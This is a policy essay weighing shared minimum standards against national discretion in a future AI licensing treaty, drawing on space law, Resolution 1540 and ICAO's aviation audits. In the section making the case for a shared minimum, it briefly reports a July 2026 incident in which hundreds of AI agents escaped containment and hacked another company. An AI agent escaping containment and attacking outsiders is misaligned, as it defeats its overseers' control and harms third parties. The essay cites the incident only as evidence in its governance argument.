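# Shared minimum standards or national discretion: what an AI treaty should require of national licences

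## What a treaty could require of national AI licences

A licence is an official permission without which an activity is unlawful. States license pilots, banks and pharmacies, and in recent years legislators and researchers have proposed licences for developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose training or use could endanger public safety. A treaty could commit many states to issue such licences and let each decide what its licence requires, or it could also set some shared requirements, such as tests before release, protection against theft and reports of accidents. No AI treaty of either kind is in force, so any judgement about which would work better has to rest on older regimes in other fields, national AI rules and argument.

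*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) is a useful inventory of what an AI licence can cover, though it is about US domestic law and predates the current generation of models. It divides the work into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it to users. A regulator can issue one licence for the whole process or a separate one for each stage. Smith expects licence terms to cover information security, to prevent theft of the model; evaluation, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do dangerous things); and monitoring after release, because some dangers appear only in use.

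### From a promise between states to a rule for a company

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so its obligations reach AI developers in steps. The state first promises other states that it will control frontier AI development. Its legislature then makes it an offence to train or release a frontier model without permission, names a regulator and sets penalties. The regulator grants or refuses applications, carries out inspections, and withdraws a licence when the holder breaks its terms. Finally, the regulator or a court punishes anyone who trains or releases a frontier model without permission. In some legal systems a treaty becomes domestic law on ratification, but the state must still write the application form, staff the regulator and set the fines.

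A developer that breaks the terms of its licence answers to the state that issued it, while a state that fails to pass or enforce the required law answers to the other parties to the treaty. These two lines of responsibility leave a gap, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a developer incorporated in state A trains its model in a data centre in state B and serves users in state C. All three states have joined a treaty whose only substantive clause requires each party to forbid frontier AI development that it has not authorised. B passes a licensing law under which the regulator issues a licence to any developer that submits a form with its name, the address of its data centre and a fee. B has complied fully, so C has no grounds for complaint under the treaty, even though C's residents are the ones using the model.

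### Four grades of obligation

Possible clauses differ in how much they leave to B. The sample wording in the table is illustrative; no treaty in force contains it.

| Grade | Sample clause | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A licence must exist | "Each party shall forbid anyone to develop a frontier AI model without a licence from that party." | None. The form is enough. |
| 2. The licence must cover listed topics | "Every licence shall include terms on safety evaluations, on the security of the model and on the reporting of incidents." | The form gains three headings. B decides what goes under each. |
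| 3. The licence must meet a stated minimum | "No party shall grant a licence unless an independent evaluator has tested the model for the dangers in the annex and the developer has undertaken to report serious incidents within three days. A party may demand more." | B must turn some applicants away. |
| 4. The licence must be identical everywhere | "Each party shall grant licences on the terms in the annex and on no others." | B must apply the annex, and A may not ask for more than the annex. |

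Grade 1 leaves each state free to decide what its licence requires and who gets one. Grade 2 constrains B less than it seems to, since B can write that "the developer shall carry out such evaluations as it considers appropriate" and still comply. Still, Grade 2 requires B's regulator to raise the subject of security and lets the other parties compare the answers.

Grade 3 is a minimum standard whose value depends almost entirely on the annex. If the annex requires only "adequate testing", the clause is in practice no stronger than grade 2, because B will accept whatever the developer did as adequate. A usable minimum has to name something that a regulator, and later an outsider, can check. Grade 4 is full harmonisation, and its burden falls mainly on the strict state. For example, A could not require evaluators to be stationed permanently inside laboratories unless the annex provided for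 it.

A treaty can use different grades for different requirements. For example, it could set a fixed deadline for incident reports (grade 3) but only list evaluations as a topic (grade 2). A high grade does not guarantee enforcement. B could enact the grade 3 clause word for word and never review an applicant's file. Some regimes therefore add a conformity audit, an outside check on whether a state's law and regulator meet the agreed standards.

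The stage at which the duty applies matters as much as the grade. Smith warns that rules aimed only at deployment miss earlier risks, such as a rival state stealing a model during training from a poorly secured computing cluster. In the three-state case, a strict deployment licence in C would not stop a thief in B.

### The case for a shared minimum

Governments most often argue that harm crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 about AI that operates outside human control, a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the same reason for backing common safeguards, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports. The same article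 describes the incident that most strengthened this argument. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident does not prove that a treaty is necessary, but a rule that applied only when a model goes on sale in C would be the wrong way to address such harm, because the damage came from a failure of containment and affected an outsider.

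The second argument, about competition, comes from inside the companies. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", describing pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement concerned the pace of automated AI research and did not mention licences, but the same pressure would act on a state that asked more of its applicants than its neighbours did. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who worked on AI policy, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay of late June 2026, that developers recoup much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release. Each week of delay is therefore expensive, and on that reasoning B's form is worth real money to the developer from A. The idea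 that developers may move training to get an easier licence is only an inference from these incentives. Merchant shipping, where owners can choose their flag, has a much longer record on this question.

A shared minimum would also let states rely on each other. Suppose C wants to admit the model without repeating every test. C can learn from B's licence only that B received a form. If B had to meet a grade 3 clause, C would at least know which tests an independent evaluator had run, and the two could move towards mutual recognition, in which states accept each other's licences or test results.

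These arguments rest on a doubt about who would set licence terms if no outside body did. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contends that those who gain from weak oversight cannot set their own rules. Its evidence is that, over the past two years, all three of the largest developers retreated from safety promises they had made or found ways past them, and no outside standard stopped them. ARI is addressing Congress about companies, so applying its argument to states is an extension, though a plausible one, because B also gains from weak terms if it wants data centres.

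### The case for leaving the terms to each state

The strongest reason for discretion, at least for now, is that nobody is sure what a good licence should require. Smith called the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy" in January 2024. Two and a half years later, Ball thought a US safety standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. He also argued that developers learn what safe behaviour looks like mainly from large-scale use by real people, so rules drafted beforehand will often be wrong. A treaty annex would be harder to keep current than a domestic standard if dozens of states had to agree on each change.

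The history of computer security negotiations suggests how slow that can be. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an article by a defence and technology adviser in The Indian Express, recounts that a UN expert group first met in 2004, spent a decade establishing that international law applies to cyberspace, and produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015. Its next round ended in deadlock. The article recommends layers of governance instead of a single treaty: binding national law where the laboratories are, internationally agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing before release, mandatory incident reports across borders, and international verification for only the most capable systems. This amounts to minimum standards at a few points and national discretion elsewhere.

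A licensing mistake also does more harm when every country shares it. Smith feared that overly broad or complex licensing would entrench a few powerful companies or needlessly halt progress. Other states can see and avoid that error if one state makes it, but if it is written into a treaty annex, every party makes it at once and none is left to demonstrate an alternative. Even OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", hoped that the resulting instruments would not become sprawling. National experiments need not lead to permanent divergence, however. Wong has suggested that interested countries begin incident reporting with a pilot and build a wider framework only after learning what works, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

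Legal systems also differ. The Indian Express column contrasts the EU's binding, risk-tiered legislation with American reliance on voluntary commitments and China's state-directed control of particular sectors. A clause that assumes a regulator can refuse a licence would fit the EU's system far more easily than the American one. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November 2026 that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, while asking for closer exchanges on risk assessment.

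The United States argues bluntly from sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" (Anews, *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence*, 2026). He said American representatives would legislate for Americans, and added, "You should do the same for your people." MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also reports his remark that a global regulator will not secure a prosperous future.

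National regulators, not a global one, would apply a minimum standard, and each state would consent to it, so it is unclear how much of this objection would apply to a modest grade 3 treaty. Most of it might, given that Kratsios also warned against dialogue that might "drift towards global governance". The principle is hardest to apply in the three-state case, where C can legislate for its own people and ban the model but cannot secure a data centre in B through its own statutes.

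The argument from uncertainty is better than the argument from sovereignty, but it doesn't apply to every possible term. It is a strong reason not to write test scores into an annex. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a duty to admit independent evaluators or report serious incidents, since neither depends on knowing the right score in advance. Ball doubts early standards more than most, but he was not defending a licence without content, since his complaint was that developers could not find out what the requirements were.

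### Where matters stand in late 2026

That complaint concerned events in Washington. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, officially, set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. The administration then withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request, on the account in Hyperdimensional. Ball called the result a de facto licensing regime, and ARI, which wants much stricter regulation than he does, used nearly the same phrase in August. Neither could point to published criteria. Ball believed that the administration itself did not know what would satisfy it, so that the answer to every request would be no. (His essay opens with a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views.)

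A grade 1 treaty, which requires only a licence, would have accommodated both state B, which approves everyone, and the US government, which by Ball's account was refusing everyone. The American restrictions also affected users abroad, who depended on decisions whose criteria they could not read. At their summit of 15 to 17 June, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). On 25 June, with the restrictions only weeks old, a US under secretary of state again rejected a global framework, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

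Other governments moved the opposite way. On 21 September Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched a statement, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, on governments to "develop and coordinate common standards" and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement does not use the word "licence", and "common standards" could mean anything from grade 2 to grade 4. The call is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

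Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The Independent Singapore reported at the end of October that nine more countries had followed, which makes 29 countries, or 30 if its own launch count of 21 is used. The United States and China had still not signed, though China has called for shared global governance and the two have agreed to hold a dialogue. Leaders from 31 countries joined a follow-up meeting on 28 October, after which experts from interested states were to examine possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

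Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, France and Canada signed a second text, the Paris call of 9 November, but the US and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promised common technical standards. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that they also agreed to work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. In the same article, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, objects that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up. Three days after the Paris call, Britain and Norway settled on vaguer language in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which aims at "more complementary and interoperable" governance, meaning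 national rules that fit together without being the same.

EU ministers meeting in Brussels on 1 December called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate the agreement. His government had already proposed putting external evaluators into the laboratories that develop advanced models, and a grade 3 clause could contain a term of this kind.

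## Space activities and weapons materials: a duty to authorise, with criteria left to states

Two instruments come close to the grade 1 clause, which requires only that a licence exist. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) covers private activity in space. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) covers materials that terrorists or smugglers could use for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Both are decades old, so there is a record of how states carry out a duty that sets no criteria.

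### The duty in Article VI

The *Outer Space Treaty*, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, provides that private activities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". The article containing this requirement has nothing on safety, debris or insurance, and does not explain how to tell which state is the appropriate one. When the treaty was signed in 1967, there was hardly anyone to license. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, the United States wanted room for companies, and they compromised on authorisation by a state.

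The article still requires states to supervise operators after licensing them, so a state that issued a licence and never checked on the operator again would be in breach. The state is also responsible for what its companies do in space. Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space*, by a legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, calls this exceptional, since states are ordinarily responsible for the acts of private citizens only when they instruct, direct, control or adopt them. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object, procures the launch, or lends its territory or facilities is a "launching state" and may have to pay for the damage the object does. Where several states qualify, each is liable for the whole sum.

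A government that licenses carelessly may therefore have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason of its own to ask for insurance and sound design. An AI treaty that copied only the duty to authorise would not create that incentive.

### What states did with the freedom

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Schematic Overview of National Regulatory Frameworks for Space Activities* (2025) summarises the rules of about fifty states, fewer than half of the treaty's parties. Some entries do not describe licensing. Chile's describes an advisory committee, Türkiye's a decree that set up a space agency, and Spain's a register of launched objects. The list depends partly on what governments send in, so it can also miss laws. On this evidence, a few dozen states license private operators. The other parties are not necessarily in breach, because a state with no space companies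 has nothing to authorise.

Sweden did not pass its Act until 1982, fifteen years after the treaty, and Britain followed in 1986. Belgium legislated in 2005 and Austria's Act took effect in 2011, followed by laws in Algeria (2019), Slovenia (2022), Azerbaijan (2023) and Slovakia (2024). Malta was still working on a bill in November 2026, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). The dates suggest that states legislate when they have or want an industry to regulate, rather than when they ratify.

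India is the awkward case, because it was launching other countries' satellites long before it had a space statute. *Do National Space Laws Look Beyond Liability for Damage?* examined India's Space Activities Bill in 2018, when it was still a draft. The Free Press Journal's *India's Space Insurance Blind Spot* describes the country's rules on financial liability as still fragmented. A survey of Asia by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, found that national space laws remain unevenly distributed across the region.

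The laws' requirements also differ. Austria requires operators to follow the state of the art and internationally recognised guidelines on debris, while Argentina requires them to tell the national registry what precautions they have taken against pollution. Austria makes insurance compulsory but can waive it for science, research or education. Russia's compulsory insurance covers cosmonauts and ground personnel, and operators are separately liable for damage to others. Slovakia's insurance rules favour operators who guarantee that their satellites will be fully disposed of on re-entry. Armenia's 2020 law is of a different type, which the UN committee describes as an industry-promoting regime, with easier licensing and tax exemptions.

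National licensing laws also differ in scope. Britain's Outer Space Act applies to British nationals and companies wherever they operate. In the United States, the Department of Transportation licenses launches, the Department of Commerce licenses private imaging satellites, and the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio use. According to Just Security, the White House acknowledged in 2016 that there was "no clear path" to authorise newer activities such as servicing satellites in orbit. By then the United States, which has some of the oldest and most detailed space rules in the world, had gone almost fifty years without fully covering the activities that Article VI requires it to authorise.

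### Swarm Technologies

In April 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, applied to the FCC to fly four test satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter of the size of a standard 10-centimetre cube. The FCC, which weighs collision risk as well as radio interference, refused in December. According to the refusal letter, quoted by SpaceNews, objects that small were too hard to track reliably, so other operators could not plan to avoid them. An Indian rocket carried the satellites into orbit anyway on 12 January 2018. The FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018) records that Swarm admitted the launch only after the regulator had discovered it.

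Swarm failed one of the FCC's own criteria. No treaty sets a minimum size for satellites, and in 2014 the FCC authorised 128 that were smaller than Swarm's.

Whether the United States broke Article VI depends on what kind of duty the article imposes. Just Security argues that the United States was the appropriate state, since Swarm was an American company already supervised by the FCC, and that it was not in breach, because it had a working procedure and used it to refuse permission. On that reading, a state must have a procedure and apply it, but need not guarantee that nobody will fly without permission. A stricter reader could answer that "assuring" conformity, as the treaty puts it, ought to mean more than sending a letter, though Just Security treats that reading as too literal.

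India's duty is less clear, because lawyers disagree about what counts as a state's "national activities". If the phrase covers only what a state's own nationals do, India had no obligation under Article VI to check Swarm's papers. If it covers everything within a state's jurisdiction, including its territory, India shared the responsibility. Under the Liability Convention, India was plainly a launching state. The United States arguably was too, because its company procured the launch, though the Netherlands holds that a private customer's purchase does not make its government liable. The satellites hit nothing, so no one had to decide which states were liable.

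In practice each participant relied on somebody else. Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, had contracted with an American broker, Spaceflight. According to The Quint's *Space customers should get necessary government permissions* (2018), Antrix said that obtaining permissions was the customer's job. ThePrint reported that Spaceflight had not made sure it held up-to-date FCC documents, and that it was unclear what checks the Indian side performed. Brazil's rules would have caught the problem, because an applicant for a launch licence there must prove that its home state has licensed it under Article VI. The treaty did not oblige India to require such proof.

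Swarm faced consequences under American communications law. In December 2018 it agreed to pay $900,000, follow a five-year compliance plan and file reports before each launch for three years (Fortune, 2018). Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the sum probably too small to deter anyone but expected the bad publicity to do so (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* reports that the broker promised to check its customers' licences in future. By then Swarm had already returned to orbit with permission.

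Both sides of the argument over bare duties can use this case. Wagner (2018), in *Bees in space*, thought it might be the first publicly known unauthorised deployment since space law began. If so, one known violation in half a century is a good record, though for most of that time few private companies could reach orbit. But Swarm was penalised only because its home state had a law, a capable regulator and the will to act. Had the company been incorporated in a state without them, Article VI would have given the FCC no power over it. The AI parallel is a developer that fails its home regulator's tests and rents computing power abroad. There is a separate dispute over which state should then be answerable, but a clause like Brazil's would at least make the host state ask what the home regulator had decided.

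### The EU's plan to replace national space laws

On 25 June 2025 the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act, a regulation that would replace member states' divergent requirements with common ones. *EU Space Act* (Nacimiento, 2026) lists its stated aims as safety, resilience against cyberattack, the long-term sustainability of space operations and less regulatory fragmentation. Congestion in orbit is part of the reason for the proposal. The number of working satellites doubled between 2020 and 2023 to more than 9,000, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*. The proposal also has a commercial motive, since a single set of rules would spare companies from learning a new one in each country.

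The proposed EU Space Act was not law in late 2026. In May, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026), the member states thought the latest compromise text was moving in the right direction but had not settled its scope, its governance, or its treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, argued that military potential makes no difference to the risk of debris or collision, and hoped for agreement by the end of the year, Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act* reported. On 19 November the European Parliament's industry committee adopted its position by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening talks with the member states.

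Some of the committee's changes would loosen the common rules. Small companies would be exempt from certain environmental assessments, and some applications would count as approved if the regulator missed its deadline, which fits poorly with a duty to authorise. Common rules can therefore require less than a strict member would have chosen alone.

Foreign operators could enter the European market under an equivalence determination, a revocable EU finding that another state's rules achieve the same result as its own. The committee wants to limit these findings to four years, extendable by one, and to make them depend on access for European firms in return. Oh Lam (2026), in *Space-Based Data Providers in the EU and U.S*, points out that the United States has no single space regulator able to offer that reciprocity. According to UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law*, about a dozen American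 officials were in Brussels on the day of the vote to oppose the Act. They objected, among other things, to its reach over foreign satellites. The American practice of dividing Article VI responsibilities among several agencies harmed nobody while each state kept to its own rules, but it has become an obstacle now that the EU, a large market, wants to compare systems.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state without ratification. The resolution requires states to outlaw the acquisition and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, and to maintain "appropriate effective" measures to account for sensitive materials,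 protect them physically and control their export. Export controls normally work through licences, but the Council did not specify what a licence must require. It encouraged states to draw up lists of controlled goods but did not supply one.

No one has the job of judging whether a state's measures are "effective" in practice. A committee of the Council's members, with a small group of experts, tracks implementation using a matrix for each state, with rows for obligations and columns for nuclear, chemical and biological materials. The experts fill it in from the state's own reports and other official information, so an entry shows that a law or measure exists on paper. The committee warns that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. It uses them mostly to start conversations and to match states that need help with states that offer it. It visits states only by invitation and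 cannot punish them.

More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have submitted at least a first report. The latest comprehensive review, finished in 2022, eighteen years after the resolution, counted more national measures than the 2016 review but still found gaps, with controls on biological materials among the weaker areas. The committee could say how many states had a rule on a given subject, but not how many of those rules would stop a theft. The Council then extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and asked for another review by the end of 2027.

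### How well the defence of a bare duty holds

Supporters of a duty to authorise without shared criteria can point to wide membership. The Outer Space Treaty includes every major space power, and Resolution 1540 binds all UN members. But the resolution is a poor precedent for AI, because it binds every member only because the Security Council imposed it, not because its terms were mild. Any of the five permanent members could veto an AI equivalent, and the American government has already told the Council that it rejects global control of AI. The Outer Space Treaty is the better comparison because states chose to join it, though many of them had no space industry and so gave up nothing.

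Leaving the criteria to states helps a treaty reach signature quickly, but it does not ensure that national laws follow quickly. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and was in force by October, yet Sweden's Act on Space Activities came fifteen years later. Developers of frontier AI replace their leading models within months, so a comparable delay would leave the duty without effect for the whole period in which it mattered most. A deadline for national legislation would help, and it would not require the parties to agree on a single safety test.

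The remaining claim is that a bare duty gives later standards something to attach to. This has happened within states, where the FCC overhauled its debris rules in 2020 without any change to the treaty, and Austria turned non-binding guidelines into licence conditions. It has not happened between states. Malysheva's *Some Trends on Current Developments in International Space Law* (2026) describes a field in which treaty-making has stagnated under the consensus rule while national laws fill the gap and diverge. At the UN space committee's legal session in 2026, a delegate citing US space policy said that "we do not need further legally binding agreements", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

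Neither the treaty nor the resolution contains a procedure for adding technical criteria, so tightening either one requires a new negotiation, in which any state satisfied with the existing text can refuse. A grade 1 AI treaty would probably be just as hard to tighten unless its original text also set out who may propose an annex, how many votes are needed to adopt it, and what happens to a party that objects.

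## Civil aviation: minimum standards, a right to depart from them, and audits of regulators

In December 1944, 52 states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago. Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, it has had a procedure for adding technical criteria from the start. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states, which can write minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports. Most of these standards work like the grade 3 clause, in that a state may set stricter rules. Unusually, the Chicago Convention also lets a state do less if it tells the others.

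Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on what AI could borrow from older institutions, includes ICAO because it defines global standards. According to the foreword, formal treaty commitments were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War, when ICAO began, than they are now.

### How a standard comes into force

Article 37 commits states to seek the highest practicable uniformity in their aviation rules and empowers ICAO to adopt standards and recommended practices on subjects that include airworthiness and the licensing of crews. ICAO publishes these as annexes to the Convention. Standards use the word "shall" and recommended practices the word "should". In the annex on safety management, for example, a standard requires states to give their inspectors guidance on conflicts of interest, but paying inspectors well enough to keep them is only a recommended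 practice.

Under Articles 54 and 90, the ICAO Council, 36 states elected by the full membership, adopts an annex or an amendment by a two-thirds majority (24 votes). ICAO then sends the text to every member. It takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of members (97 of 193) have registered their disapproval. A state that does nothing has accepted the text. The Council is about to grow from 36 seats to 40 (Caribbean Focus), now that enough states have approved the change (Flight Safety Foundation, *Safety News*, 2026). A two-thirds majority will then take 27 votes.

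This procedure partly answers the worry that a treaty annex could never keep up with AI. In aviation, two dozen votes are enough to make a change, and no state has to ratify it. The delay comes afterwards, while states rewrite their own laws. The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes* describes new standards that give accident investigators immediate access to all evidence but that will not apply until 23 November 2028, so that countries have time to adapt. An AI annex could use the same voting rule with a shorter deadline, though states with slow legislatures would then miss it more often.

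Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference at once, or within sixty days if the standard has been amended. ICAO then tells the other members. The state needs nobody's approval and doesn't have to show that its rule is as safe as the standard.

Article 33 gives states a reason to comply anyway. Every member must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the state where an aircraft is registered, as long as that state's requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum. Under Articles 39 and 40, a state below the minimum must list the shortcomings on the certificate or licence, and the holder may fly abroad only with the permission of each country entered.

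### Pilots over sixty

Annex 1, on personnel licensing, sets the age at which pilots must stop flying for international airlines, a standard simple enough to follow through all three articles. For many years the limit for captains was 60. In November 2006 ICAO raised it to 65 on flights with two pilots, provided the other pilot was under 60. It dropped that condition in 2014.

American law still required airline pilots to retire at 60. The United States was free to keep this stricter rule, but Article 33 obliged it to accept foreign licences that met the new standard. A foreign airline's captain could therefore fly into New York at 63, three years after an American airline's captain had to retire. Congress raised the American limit to 65 in December 2007.

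No treaty provision required Congress to do that. The pressure came from combining a minimum standard with a duty of recognition, which makes a strict state's extra requirements bind only its own industry. In the three-state case, a treaty with both features would let A demand more of its own developers, but A would have to admit models licensed by B on the minimum terms. A's developers would soon object. This arrangement has lasted in aviation, probably because the minimum is high enough for most strict states to tolerate it.

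The rule also applies to countries with looser limits. A country that let its captains fly until 68 could do so on domestic flights indefinitely. It could also notify the difference and send those captains abroad, but any country on the route may turn them away.

All this depends on states reporting their differences. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for doing so. Four in five had trouble identifying significant differences and publishing them in the official handbook that foreign operators consult. If a state reports no differences, other states cannot tell whether it complies with the standards or has never checked.

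### Audits of the regulator

Notification relies on states to report accurately on themselves, and for decades ICAO had no systematic way to check their reports. Accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s, and governments expected more as traffic grew. In 1999 ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. Its teams examine each country's aviation regulator and the laws it works under, while the regulator remains responsible for overseeing airlines. Shipping and banking have similar conformity audits. Since 2013 ICAO has also updated its results between full audits, using evidence that states submit and shorter visits to check corrections.

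The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working regulator. The table lists them with ICAO's average scores, in per cent. The last two columns compare Europe and the North Atlantic with Western and Central Africa.

| Critical element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
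| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| 3. An authority with defined functions, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| 5. Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 | 77.4 | 65.7 |
| 6. Checks before a licence or certificate is issued | 69.4 | 74.0 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 7. Surveillance of licence holders afterwards | 58.6 | 63.1 | 76.8 | 48.5 |
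| 8. Resolution of safety problems, including enforcement | 55.1 | 57.1 | 70.5 | 35.7 |

The African region has nearly caught up with Europe on aviation law and is slightly ahead on detailed regulations, but it scores about half as much on resolving the problems that inspectors find. Worldwide, scores have also risen faster for setting up the system (the first five elements, up an average of 9.6 points in ten years) than for using it (the last three, up about 3.7). States can copy a model law within a year or two, but they have to pay inspectors every month. A grade 3 AI treaty whose audit covered only legislation would therefore miss the area where states differ most.

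The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The score, called "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory. If 700 questions apply to a state and 490 are marked satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent, and correcting 35 of the failures raises its score to 75. Every question has equal weight, so a gap in a procedures manual lowers the score as much as the lack of a power to suspend an airline. ICAO also calculates separate scores for the questions that bear most directly on operational safety, and for elements 6 to 8.

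ICAO put the global average at 69 per cent in July 2026. Small changes in this figure mean little, since published figures for the same date differ. For the end of 2024, the report on the audit programme gave 68.67 per cent, while ICAO (2025), a paper for member states, gave 67.71. Fiji's regulator cited 70 per cent for the world and 66.6 for Asia and the Pacific in FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). A plain average of ICAO's regional results in its eight audit areas, from personnel licensing to accident investigation, runs from about 64 per cent in Eastern and Southern Africa to about 78 in Europe and the North Atlantic. For the world as a whole, this method gives a result two or three points above ICAO's own average, so it is better for ranking regions than for estimating their exact levels.

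ICAO issues its gravest finding, a "significant safety concern", when a state lets an airline or other licence holder keep operating without meeting the minimum in the state's own rules and ICAO's standards, creating an immediate safety risk to international aviation. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. This kind of finding fits state B's licence in name only, but an auditor could make it only if the treaty set a minimum to measure the licence against.

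Anyone can look up a state's scores by technical area on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page and compare them with the world average. ICAO also names states with an open safety concern, and notes that the concern does not necessarily mean a particular airline or airport is unsafe. It sends the detailed findings to the state and to all other members, so that they can decide for themselves what to do.

ICAO cannot force a state to accept an audit on the scheduled date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities for 2025 and seven postponements. In the same year, auditors made 2,862 findings and closed 985. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six states, including Somalia and Yemen. Some published scores are old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, sees a need to explore time limits on them, but ICAO has not yet made a decision.

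### Whether higher scores mean fewer accidents

ICAO's own evidence that the audits save lives is weak. In its report on the programme, it applied the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 to the traffic of later years, and found that fewer fatal accidents had occurred than this rate would have produced. But the audits began everywhere at about the same time, so there are no unaudited states to compare with, and aircraft, warning systems and pilot training were also improving. ICAO itself credits technology and other oversight measures alongside the audits.

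ICAO compared successive results for states audited more than once between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO interprets this as a positive effect of the programme. But more than two in five repeat audits produced a lower score, which suggests either that regulators' performance declines quickly or that the measurement is noisy.

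A better test would follow individual states and check whether those whose scores rose went on to have fewer accidents than similar states whose scores did not. This is difficult because fatal accidents are now so rare. The world had ten in 2024 and four in 2025, when there were some 38 million flights and a single crash caused 260 of the year's 387 deaths. Africa, which has the lowest scores, also had the highest accident rate in 2025, according to airline industry figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026). But poor countries tend to have weak regulators, older aircraft and badly equipped runways together, so this pattern does not show how much weak regulation contributes. The same figures list airport facilities as a factor in 16 per cent of accidents worldwide.

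This problem would be worse for auditors of AI regulators, since the disasters that a frontier AI licence is meant to prevent may never have happened. The auditors would have to judge a regulator by whether it does its job, which is roughly what elements 6 to 8 measure.

### American downgrades and the European list

ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines. But under Article 6 of the Convention, scheduled international flights need a country's permission to enter, so a government with an attractive market can set its own conditions.

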